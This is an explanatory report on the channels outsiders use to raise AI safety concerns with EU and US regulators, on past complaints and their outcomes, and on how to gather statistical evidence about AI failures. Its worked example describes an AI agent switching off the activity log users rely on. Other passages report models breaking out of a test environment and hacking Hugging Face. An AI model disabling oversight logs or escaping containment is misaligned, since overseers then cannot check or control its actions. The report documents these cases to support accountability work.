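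Most complaints go to national market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, but in July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many of the best-known AI products. With some exceptions, the amendment on EUR-Lex covers systems whose provider, or another part of the same company, also made the underlying model. It also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A complaint about a developer's own chatbot therefore normally goes to the AI Office.

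The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach in detail. The AI Office promises to tell complainants if a complaint is outside its remit, and can pass it to a national authority with their consent, but does not promise to tell them whether it will investigate.

The form also excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the rules for models. An outside expert who thinks a developer has failed to test a model for dangerous abilities can't use the form to report it, even though few outsiders would know more about the problem.

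*Article 89* provides a separate channel for complaints about those rules, open only to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The complaint must identify the rule and explain how the developer broke it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for supporting evidence where possible and commits the Commission to examining what it receives, but sets no deadline for a decision.

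A downstream company has good reason not to complain, because it depends on the developer it would be accusing. It must sign the complaint, and the Commission may have to let the developer see the file, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out. This complaint route will probably attract more disputes about missing documentation than warnings about dangerous models.

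*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft rules from October 2026 would give platform and model operators access to its case files only through outside advisers. That could give complainants some protection. The draft would also let certain investigative steps restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a total of ten years, so a slow investigation would be less likely to run out of time.

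### Following one university finding

Suppose a university team tests a popular general-purpose model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In 12 of 200 tests, the model switches off the activity log that users rely on to check its work. The developer sells its own agent, and hundreds of other companies have built products on the same model.

The Commission publishes the names of the scientific panel's members, so the team could write to one of them. If that member found the evidence convincing, she could start preparing an alert and look for 30 colleagues to support it. But she has no duty to reply, and confidentiality rules could stop her from telling the team what happened next, so it might never learn whether the panel had sent an alert.

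The panel could also hear from the team in public, though the team has no right to request a hearing. If at least three panel members request a hearing with outside groups, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The Commission must then publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, which would give the team a public record of its evidence.

An Article 85 complaint would probably fail. The finding is mainly about the model, which the complaints form excludes. The team could complain about the developer's own agent instead, but it would have to identify a rule the agent had broken. The Act's requirements on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and the July amendment postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

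The team could make a much stronger complaint if it found that a chatbot was generating sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act has banned AI systems that do this since 2 December 2026, so the team could point to a clear rule and attach its results.

To use the downstream channel, the team would need a company that builds on the model to sign the complaint. The university itself might qualify if it had put into service its own tutoring chatbot built on the model. It would still have to link the missing logs to a duty in Articles 53 to 55, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

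Finally, the team could take its finding to a national authority and ask for help. If that authority formally asks the AI Office to act on an AI system under the office's sole supervision, the office must say within four months that it intends to act or explain why it won't. This is one of the strongest duties to answer in the amended Act, but the office owes the answer to the authority, not to the team. Because the duty covers AI systems, the authority would have to present the problem as a fault in the developer's agent.

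By March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission who their national contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The team can also offer its expertise informally. In November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk, through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. A workshop could influence how the office tests models in general, but wouldn't oblige it to test this one.

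### The first months of enforcement

No qualified alert was publicly known by 5 December 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have published a count of complaints. The rules don't clearly require the Commission to publish alerts, so the panel could have sent one without the public knowing.

The Commission has started questioning model developers without a known alert. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also had new incidents to consider, including one OpenAI confirmed in July, in which two of the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as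 高 reports.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office asked the companies about every case of a model breaching containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes they had made since.

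The panel therefore influenced an inquiry within about five months of its appointment, but it did so by advising an office that was already acting. Members may have seen no need for an alert about incidents that the AI Office was investigating. The panel will face a harder test when it is worried about a model and the office isn't. At the panel's next meeting, on 23 November, members could propose topics for future work "for discussion with the AI Office". If the office usually takes up their concerns, formal alerts may stay rare, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the panel is effective without them or too timid to issue them.

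### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public and doesn't have to reply. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents each year.

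The definition of an incident also excludes much of what outside experts find. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The university team's 12 missing logs would almost certainly not qualify.

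SB 53 may help outsiders more by making companies publish their commitments. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an expert can compare a company's promises with its conduct and report a mismatch to the state's attorney general. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and the law does not require the attorney general to answer the expert.

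New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. An outsider can send evidence to that office or to the attorney general, but has no right to a decision and can't sue a developer under the Act.

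The federal testing framework gives outsiders even fewer ways to prompt action. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that June. Those withdrawals show that the government can act quickly when it is worried about a model.

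There is no publicly known formal way for outsiders to contribute evidence to the Trump administration's AI testing framework. The administration was still refusing to release details in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An expert could petition a federal agency for a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that would be a slow way to raise a problem with a model due for release in 30 days.

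### Protection for employees

Employees who report their own company have different rights, which do little for outsiders. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and, unlike the public complaints form, covers the rules for general-purpose models. It also lets the AI Office send follow-up questions without learning who the person is. But the tool is only for people with a professional connection to the provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors and shareholders among them, as well as employees and managers.

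Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). A researcher paid by a developer to test its model may therefore be able to report a fault anonymously and with legal protection, while an academic who finds the same fault in the public version has neither anonymity nor protection.

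SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting system. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law. These protections can reveal evidence that no outsider could obtain, but they don't oblige a regulator to respond to a university or a charity.

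### The channels compared

The table shows what the authority owes the person or body that files. None of these channels requires the authority to investigate or creates a special right to challenge a refusal in court.

| Channel | Who can file | What the authority owes | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Decision within two weeks, without reasons | Not required |
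| EU panel's request for information | A rapporteur backed by a third of the panel | Decision within two weeks, with reasons for a refusal | Not required |
| EU complaint about an AI system (Article 85) | Anyone | To take the complaint into account | Not required |
| EU complaint about a model (Article 89) | Companies that build on the model | To examine the complaint, with no deadline | Not required |
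| National authority's request to the AI Office | National authorities | Answer within four months, with reasons for a refusal | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | To receive the report; review is optional | Anonymous annual summary only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Anyone, as a tip | No reply required | Annual report by the oversight office |
| US federal framework | No known channel for outsiders | Nothing known | None known |

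The public's formal rights under the AI Act are weaker than those of an American who petitions about a car or a chemical. The Act's scientific panel gets a faster decision than NHTSA or EPA must give, but it does not get the published reasons that an American petitioner receives after a refusal.

### How far outside is the panel?

Most panel members are outside experts who work mainly at universities, research groups and charities, but the panel depends heavily on the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation, and can dismiss anyone who no longer meets the conditions. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

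British consumer groups need government approval for their super-complaints too, but they gather their own evidence and can criticise the reply in public. A panel member must rely on the Commission for confidential data and keep it secret.

The members' strongest protection is their right to start an alert without permission. The AI Office cannot stop 31 of them from sending one, and it must decide on a complete alert within two weeks of receiving it. The office would also find it hard to ignore the members if they agreed that a model was dangerous, because they include well-known researchers who could damage its reputation by resigning in protest.

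The panel is an advisory body that can also issue alerts on its own initiative. It can bring outside knowledge into the AI Office, but it doesn't give other outsiders a right to be heard, so a researcher who isn't a member has to persuade a member to raise a concern.

The members' two-year terms end in mid-2028, and the Commission will decide whom to reappoint. A member who wants another term could hesitate to support an alert that embarrasses the AI Office, though there is no sign yet that this has happened.

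## What have outside complaints about AI systems achieved so far?

Outsiders have filed many complaints about AI systems since 2023, but few results can be traced to them. Regulators investigated some of the companies named, usually when journalists, courts and politicians were already paying attention. The clearest result came from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US federal campaign finance law. It refused to write the rule a petitioner wanted but clarified that an existing rule covers AI.

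### ChatGPT and the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research group, complained about OpenAI's GPT-4 to the FTC, which handles consumer protection as well as competition. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) asked the agency to investigate the company, stop further commercial releases of GPT-4 and ensure that it had proper safeguards. The FTC has no duty to answer a complaint. A CAIDP representative later asked the agency in person whether it had opened an investigation, and said that the group had not even received an acknowledgement.

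CAIDP sent more evidence on 10 July, and within days newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. CAIDP (2023) said that this was the investigation it had requested and that the FTC's questions to OpenAI closely followed its complaint. Akin's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's response that "we are confident we follow the law".

The July evidence probably came too late to prompt the investigation, since the FTC had already prepared a long list of questions. The March complaint could have prompted it, but it was one of several pressures on OpenAI at the time. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) describes a coordinated effort in which groups also called on European regulators to act. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT the same week, after a leak of users' data. In June, a radio host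 in Georgia sued OpenAI for defamation over a false statement by the chatbot. Anyone investigating ChatGPT that summer would probably have asked about privacy and false statements even without CAIDP's complaint.

Even the date of the news is a poor guide to when the FTC decided to act. Fortune (2023) reported that the news broke hours after a combative congressional hearing.

CAIDP never got the halt it wanted. In November 2023 it sent the FTC another 37 pages and urged it to issue an order, but OpenAI kept releasing models and the FTC has announced no result. In March 2025 a member of the public requested the agency's investigative file on OpenAI, but the request has no estimated completion date (Wayne, 2025, *FTC Investigation of OpenAI (Federal Trade Commission)*).

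A later complaint to the FTC about OpenAI seems to have achieved less. On 29 October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). It concerned custom versions of ChatGPT and the connections other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. EPIC (2024) accused OpenAI of unsafe security and privacy practices and significant harm to consumers. No FTC response is publicly known. The agency may have seen no need for a second investigation, and its leadership changed within three months of the filing.

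### The election petitions

In May 2023 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission over deceptive AI content in campaigns, such as a fake video of an opponent. Federal law already bars candidates from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking for their opponents, and Public Citizen wanted a rule confirming that the ban covers such content. The petition failed in June, when the commissioners split evenly on whether to seek public comments. Public Citizen filed a revised version in July, and in August the commissioners agreed to seek comments.

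The FEC refused to start a rulemaking in September 2024, 14 months after the second petition and less than two months before a presidential election. But it issued an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without changing it, to clarify that the ban applies whatever technology a candidate uses. Public Citizen got some of what it wanted, because a candidate can no longer easily argue that the ban doesn't apply to AI.

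The link between the petition and its result is unusually clear because the FEC published the petition, collected comments on it and answered it directly. Political pressure may still have helped, as campaigns had begun using AI-made images and members of Congress had written to the commission in support of the petition.

### Data protection complaints in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives complainants a stronger position than they have at the FTC. A national authority must handle each complaint, and if it doesn't report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can go to court. But a progress report meets that deadline, so a case can still take years.

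noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has used this right against OpenAI at least twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI said it couldn't correct the mistake. In March 2025 it complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included true details about his family and home town.

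OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search before the Norwegian filing, and the chatbot had stopped repeating the story. The man's immediate problem had therefore eased before any regulator acted, though noyb argued that the model might still contain the false information. It is unclear whether either complaint has led to a final decision.

noyb appeared to have a much faster success against Meta. In June 2024 it complained in 11 European countries about the company's plan to train AI on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which had been discussing it with the company before noyb filed. The complaints probably added pressure, especially as the plan was due to take effect that month. Meta made some changes and began the training in May 2025, so the pause lasted less than a year.

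### Companion chatbots and sexualised images

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and more than 20 other groups asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta, whose platforms hosted chatbots that presented themselves as therapists. In August the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether the two companies had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In September the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

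The Texas investigation closely matches the complaint, so the complaint plausibly had some influence on it. The FTC's study had a different focus and has other explanations. Reuters had just revealed internal Meta rules that permitted romantic conversations with children, and the parents of a teenager who killed himself had sued OpenAI.

Press reports influenced other officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board that September, citing news reports that linked chatbot conversations to recent suicides (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*). They called the deaths "unacceptable" (MLex, 2025). They had unusual leverage because they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

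Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two officials to reject a plan that would give OpenAI's non-profit parent a $100 billion stake in the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead negotiated concessions. After an 18-month investigation, he said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety and used its charitable assets properly (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Public Citizen did not get its main request, but its letters may have strengthened Bonta's position in the negotiations.

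Much of the later action over chatbots has been in the courts. Two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida became the first state to sue the company, and eight more states followed on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight suits and suggested that a settlement with Meta that August had encouraged the states. Texas also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

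Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. An unanswered complaint might therefore still be useful years later as evidence that a company knew about a danger.

The complaint about Grok's images was early and largely right, but it had no visible effect. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Grok's "spicy" setting, which could produce sexualised videos of real people. In January 2026 users filled X with sexualised images of women and children made with Grok. California's attorney general and Ofcom in Britain then opened investigations, by which time more people had seen the harm than when the groups complained.

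### The Midas Project and California's safety law

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of failing to follow its published safety frameworks, which California's SB 53 requires it to do.

The first accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and at that level the company's framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

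OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

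The second accusation, in September, is easier for an outsider to check. In May OpenAI had published a new framework that promised to assess each new model for four risks and give it a "risk tier" from one to three for each: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, in preview and full versions, and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers.

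OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed to its assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no category for loss of control. This objection may not settle the legal question, because OpenAI could argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them. Still, anyone can see that the tiers are missing, whereas the first dispute depended on an ability that even OpenAI couldn't measure properly.

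It is unclear whether the Midas Project also sent its accusations formally to California Attorney General Rob Bonta. But on 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

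Part of the state's case resembles the Midas Project's argument, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies. But the filing's front page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. The attack is also a much more obvious cause of the lawsuit. Fifteen states had already jointly demanded answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI itself had argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting incidents, Fortune (2026) reported.

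OpenAI said that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, an outside group without subpoena powers could hardly have uncovered the full number of incidents.

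The same month, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law rather than wait for regulators to act. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies partly on news reports of AI agents attacking or misusing other organisations' systems. The suit could not have prompted Bonta's investigation, because he had already issued subpoenas.

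### Speeding robotaxis

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition asking it to investigate whether Tesla's self-driving taxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review of the petition on 9 October. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles from the 2026 model year, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). They include the Model Y and the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

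The petitioner, whose name NHTSA left out of this document, sent links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA lists four incidents, three from social media and one from its own records that may be the petition itself. There are no known crashes or injuries.

NHTSA's 120-day limit for deciding on the petition expires on about 21 January 2027, as Lambert (2026) calculates in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. No decision was publicly known by 5 December, 73 days after the petition arrived. NHTSA is still deciding whether to open a full investigation, although some headlines called the review a "probe". Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

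The petition has already revealed NHTSA's estimate of the size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet, which Lambert says is the first federal figure he has seen. Tesla doesn't disclose how many robotaxis it operates, and in June 2026 enthusiasts who track them had counted only a few dozen active cars in Texas. Lambert suspects that NHTSA's estimate includes cars that Tesla has registered but does not yet use.

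This claim should be much easier to test than Ronald Belt's theory about Tesla's electronics. Speed limits are public, and NHTSA can ask Tesla how fast each car was going. Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, but robotaxis that run the same software may make the same mistake in the same conditions. However, NHTSA may give low priority to a small fleet with no reported injuries. It could also deny the petition and address speeding through one of its other inquiries into Tesla.

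NHTSA was already watching Tesla's robotaxis closely. Videos from their June 2025 launch in Austin showed some exceeding speed limits. The agency said it would assess reports of problems and take "any necessary actions" (Fortune, 2025). It wrote to Tesla for more information that July, but Tesla asked it to keep the answers confidential (Bloomberg Law, *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month*, 2025). In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that criticised Tesla's safety statistics.

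In the five weeks or so before it opened the petition, NHTSA had also taken two other steps concerning the robotaxis, including an order for information about how Tesla had certified the Cybercab. There was also a recent precedent involving children: in late 2025 the agency opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis that failed to stop for school buses. If NHTSA grants the petition, the videos and this earlier attention will both have contributed.

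### The filings compared

"Time taken" runs from the filing to the first relevant public action, whether or not the filing caused it.

| Filer | Regulator | Request | Duty to answer | Time taken | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDP, March 2023 | FTC | Investigate OpenAI and halt GPT-4 releases | None | Under four months to news of an investigation | No public outcome |
| Public Citizen, July 2023 | FEC | Rule on AI-made campaign deception | Yes, in a reasonable time | One month to a decision to seek comments | Refused in September 2024, but existing law clarified |
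| noyb, April 2024 and March 2025 | Austrian and Norwegian data protection authorities | Act on false statements by ChatGPT | Yes, with a progress report within three months | Unclear | No final decision known |
| noyb, June 2024 | Authorities in 11 countries | Stop Meta's AI training plan | Yes, as above | Eight days to a pause | Training began in May 2025 |
| EPIC, October 2024 | FTC | Investigate OpenAI's custom chatbots and connections | None | More than two years so far | No known response |
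| Consumer Federation of America and others, June 2025 | FTC and states | Investigate "therapist" chatbots | None | Two months to a Texas investigation | Texas investigation and FTC study followed |
| Consumer Federation of America and others, August 2025 | FTC and states | Investigate Grok's "spicy" setting | None | Five months to a California investigation | Investigation followed a public outcry |
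| The Midas Project, February and September 2026 | California attorney general | Public accusations of SB 53 breaches | None | Nine months from the first to a related lawsuit | No known SB 53 case |
| Unnamed petitioner, September 2026 | NHTSA | Investigate robotaxis for speeding | Yes, within 120 days | 16 days to open a review | Decision due by about 21 January 2027 |

### Did the filings cause the action?

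The effect of outside complaints is easier to trace at NHTSA than at most regulators, because the documents opening its investigations state what prompted them. The robotaxi document says "Prompted By: Defect Petition". When NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software in 2025, it listed articles from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes among the allegations it had considered. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so CAIDP could only look for signs of its complaint's influence by comparing the complaint with the agency's questions.

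Timing alone is weak evidence that a complaint led a regulator to act, because advocacy groups and regulators follow the same news and often turn to the same company in the same month. A close match on an unusual subject is stronger evidence, so the complaint about "therapist" chatbots is more plausibly a cause of the Texas investigation than of the FTC's study.

Press coverage can also be the way a complaint reaches regulators, rather than a rival explanation for what they do. CAIDP's complaint and the Midas Project's accusations were both reported in the news, and an official may have first read about them there. In that case the filing still contributed to whatever the official did next, even if nobody at the agency opened the document.

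These nine cases are also a poor guide to how often complaints succeed. Advocacy groups announce their filings and publicise any investigation that follows, while an individual's complaint that gets no reply usually leaves no public trace. Nobody has published a count of all complaints about AI systems, so the success rate is unknown. Some successes may also be hidden, since a regulator can question a company privately and drop the matter once the company fixes the problem. But failures are probably much more likely to go unnoticed, because a regulator that acts on a complaint often has to make its action public eventually, through a lawsuit, fine or recall.

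## What evidence can an outsider gather about an AI system?

An outsider can often prove that an AI system has done something dangerous, but proving how often this happens is harder, and proving why is usually impossible. Careful testing and record-keeping solve part of the problem. The rest depends on whether companies let outsiders test their products and see their data, and by December 2026 few laws required either.

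### What each source can prove

The most direct way to gather evidence is to test the public product, which usually requires only an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites about 20 studies in which outside researchers found flaws in AI models after their release. A test like this shows what the product did on one occasion, but not which part was responsible. If a chatbot doesn't answer a question, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked the question, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. The difference matters under the EU AI Act, which has separate rules for models and systems.

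Testers can do more with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They can keep an exact copy and give it to a regulator, who can repeat the test years later, and no company can close their account. However, a company that builds a product on the model may add its own safeguards, so a fault in the downloaded copy might not occur in the product. The models behind ChatGPT and many other popular chatbots cannot be downloaded.

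Company documents are most useful for comparing a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Many developers also publish a "system card" with each new model that describes their tests and the results. An admission in a system card is strong evidence because the company can hardly dispute it. Reassuring results are weaker evidence because, according to Longpre and colleagues, outsiders mostly cannot reproduce companies' internal tests.

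The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish risk assessments and outside audits. These reports are long and legalistic, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets AI assistants search them and cite the relevant page.

User reports can show that a system has harmed a real person. noyb needed only one invented story to file its complaint for the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT called a murderer. But user reports cannot give a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. The robotaxi petition's three videos have the same weakness. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database have it too, and because they rely heavily on press reports, a rise in entries may only mean that journalists are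 paying more attention.

Employees can reveal what a company knew about a danger and when, though outsiders may be unable to check their accounts. Government evaluators sometimes get access that the public doesn't, but a petitioner can cite only what those evaluators publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they gave their models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

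### Answers that vary and models that change

A chatbot's wording is usually partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Suppose the university team from the earlier example is right, and an AI agent switches off its activity log in 6% of tasks. If a regulator's staff repeated the test ten times, they would have a 54% chance of seeing no failure, and might conclude that the team was wrong. They would need about 50 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

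The developer may also change or withdraw the model before anyone checks. ChatGPT had stopped repeating its story about the Norwegian man by the time noyb complained. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, anyone testing them would have had to stop. Rigorous research often requires continued access to a fixed version of a model, which companies rarely provide.

Because testers cannot preserve a company's model, they should save a complete record of what it did in every run, including those in which it performed well. They should leave a copy of the record with an independent body before they contact the company. The company would then find it harder to argue that the testers had altered their results or picked the worst ones.

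### A model evidence file

The table shows what the team could submit about the activity log, with invented numbers.

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The agent's exact version, its settings and the tools it could use |
| Dates | 9 to 13 November 2026, with a shorter repeat on 30 November to check for changes |
| Prompts | The full text of 20 ordinary office tasks, such as sorting invoices; none mentions the log or tries to provoke a failure |
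| Definition of failure | The agent stops the log before finishing the task, although nobody asked it to; the team wrote this definition before testing |
| Number of runs | 200, or ten for each task |
| Failure rate | 12 failures, or 6% (95% confidence interval: 3.5% to 10.2%) |
| Comparison model | A rival company's agent on the same tasks: 2 failures in 200 runs, or 1% (0.3% to 3.6%) |
| Likely harm | Users cannot check the agent's work; out of 10,000 similar tasks a day, about 600 would have incomplete records |
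| Limits and interests | Any results that count against the claim, and who paid for the tests |
| Records | Full logs and screen recordings of every run |

The confidence interval shows how much the result might vary by chance. If the team repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval doesn't account for a badly designed test. If real users set tasks very different from those in the test, the agent might fail much more or less often than 6% of the time.

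An outsider can use the comparison to answer the developer's likely reply that every agent does this occasionally. If the two agents were equally prone to the fault, a gap as large as 12 failures to 2 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but ten runs of the same task may not be. If all 12 failures came from two tasks, the team would have found a problem with those tasks, and could say much less about office work in general. It should therefore report the failures for each task. If all 20 tasks were equally risky, the 12 failures would probably be spread across about nine of them.

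### Telling a 1% failure rate from a 3% one

Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Suppose one agent fails 1% of the time and another fails 3%, or 100 versus 300 failures over 10,000 tasks. If a tester runs each agent 100 times, there is about a 22% chance that the safer agent will fail at least as often as the other.

The next table shows the 95% confidence interval the tester would report if each agent failed exactly as often as expected.

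| Runs of each agent | Agent that fails 1% of the time | Agent that fails 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 300 | 0.3% to 2.9% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

The intervals overlap heavily at 100 runs and separate by 1,000. A standard formula gives the number of runs *n* of each agent that a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none:

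*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If each run takes five minutes, testing both agents would take more than five days of computer time. A tester who only wants to show that one agent exceeds a fixed limit of 1%, such as a rate its developer has published, needs about 350 runs, because the tester has to estimate only one rate.

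A test that finds no failures can also mislead. An agent that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. But if the law bans an output, one well-documented example may be enough evidence.

### Suspended accounts and legal threats

Longpre and colleagues reviewed AI companies' terms of service in 2024 and found that the leading companies prohibited tests for most sensitive flaws, though enforcement was often lax. The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Testers who are suspended without a refund can quickly lose hundreds of dollars.

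This evidence comes from the researchers' experience and informal talks with colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out people whom the rules deterred from testing. Some who did test may have chosen safer subjects, and if so, outsiders know least about the most sensitive flaws.

In the United States, a company might also sue a tester under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from section 1201 but said the section doesn't cover some common testing techniques, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this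 policy gives testers no right they can enforce in court and doesn't stop a company from suing.

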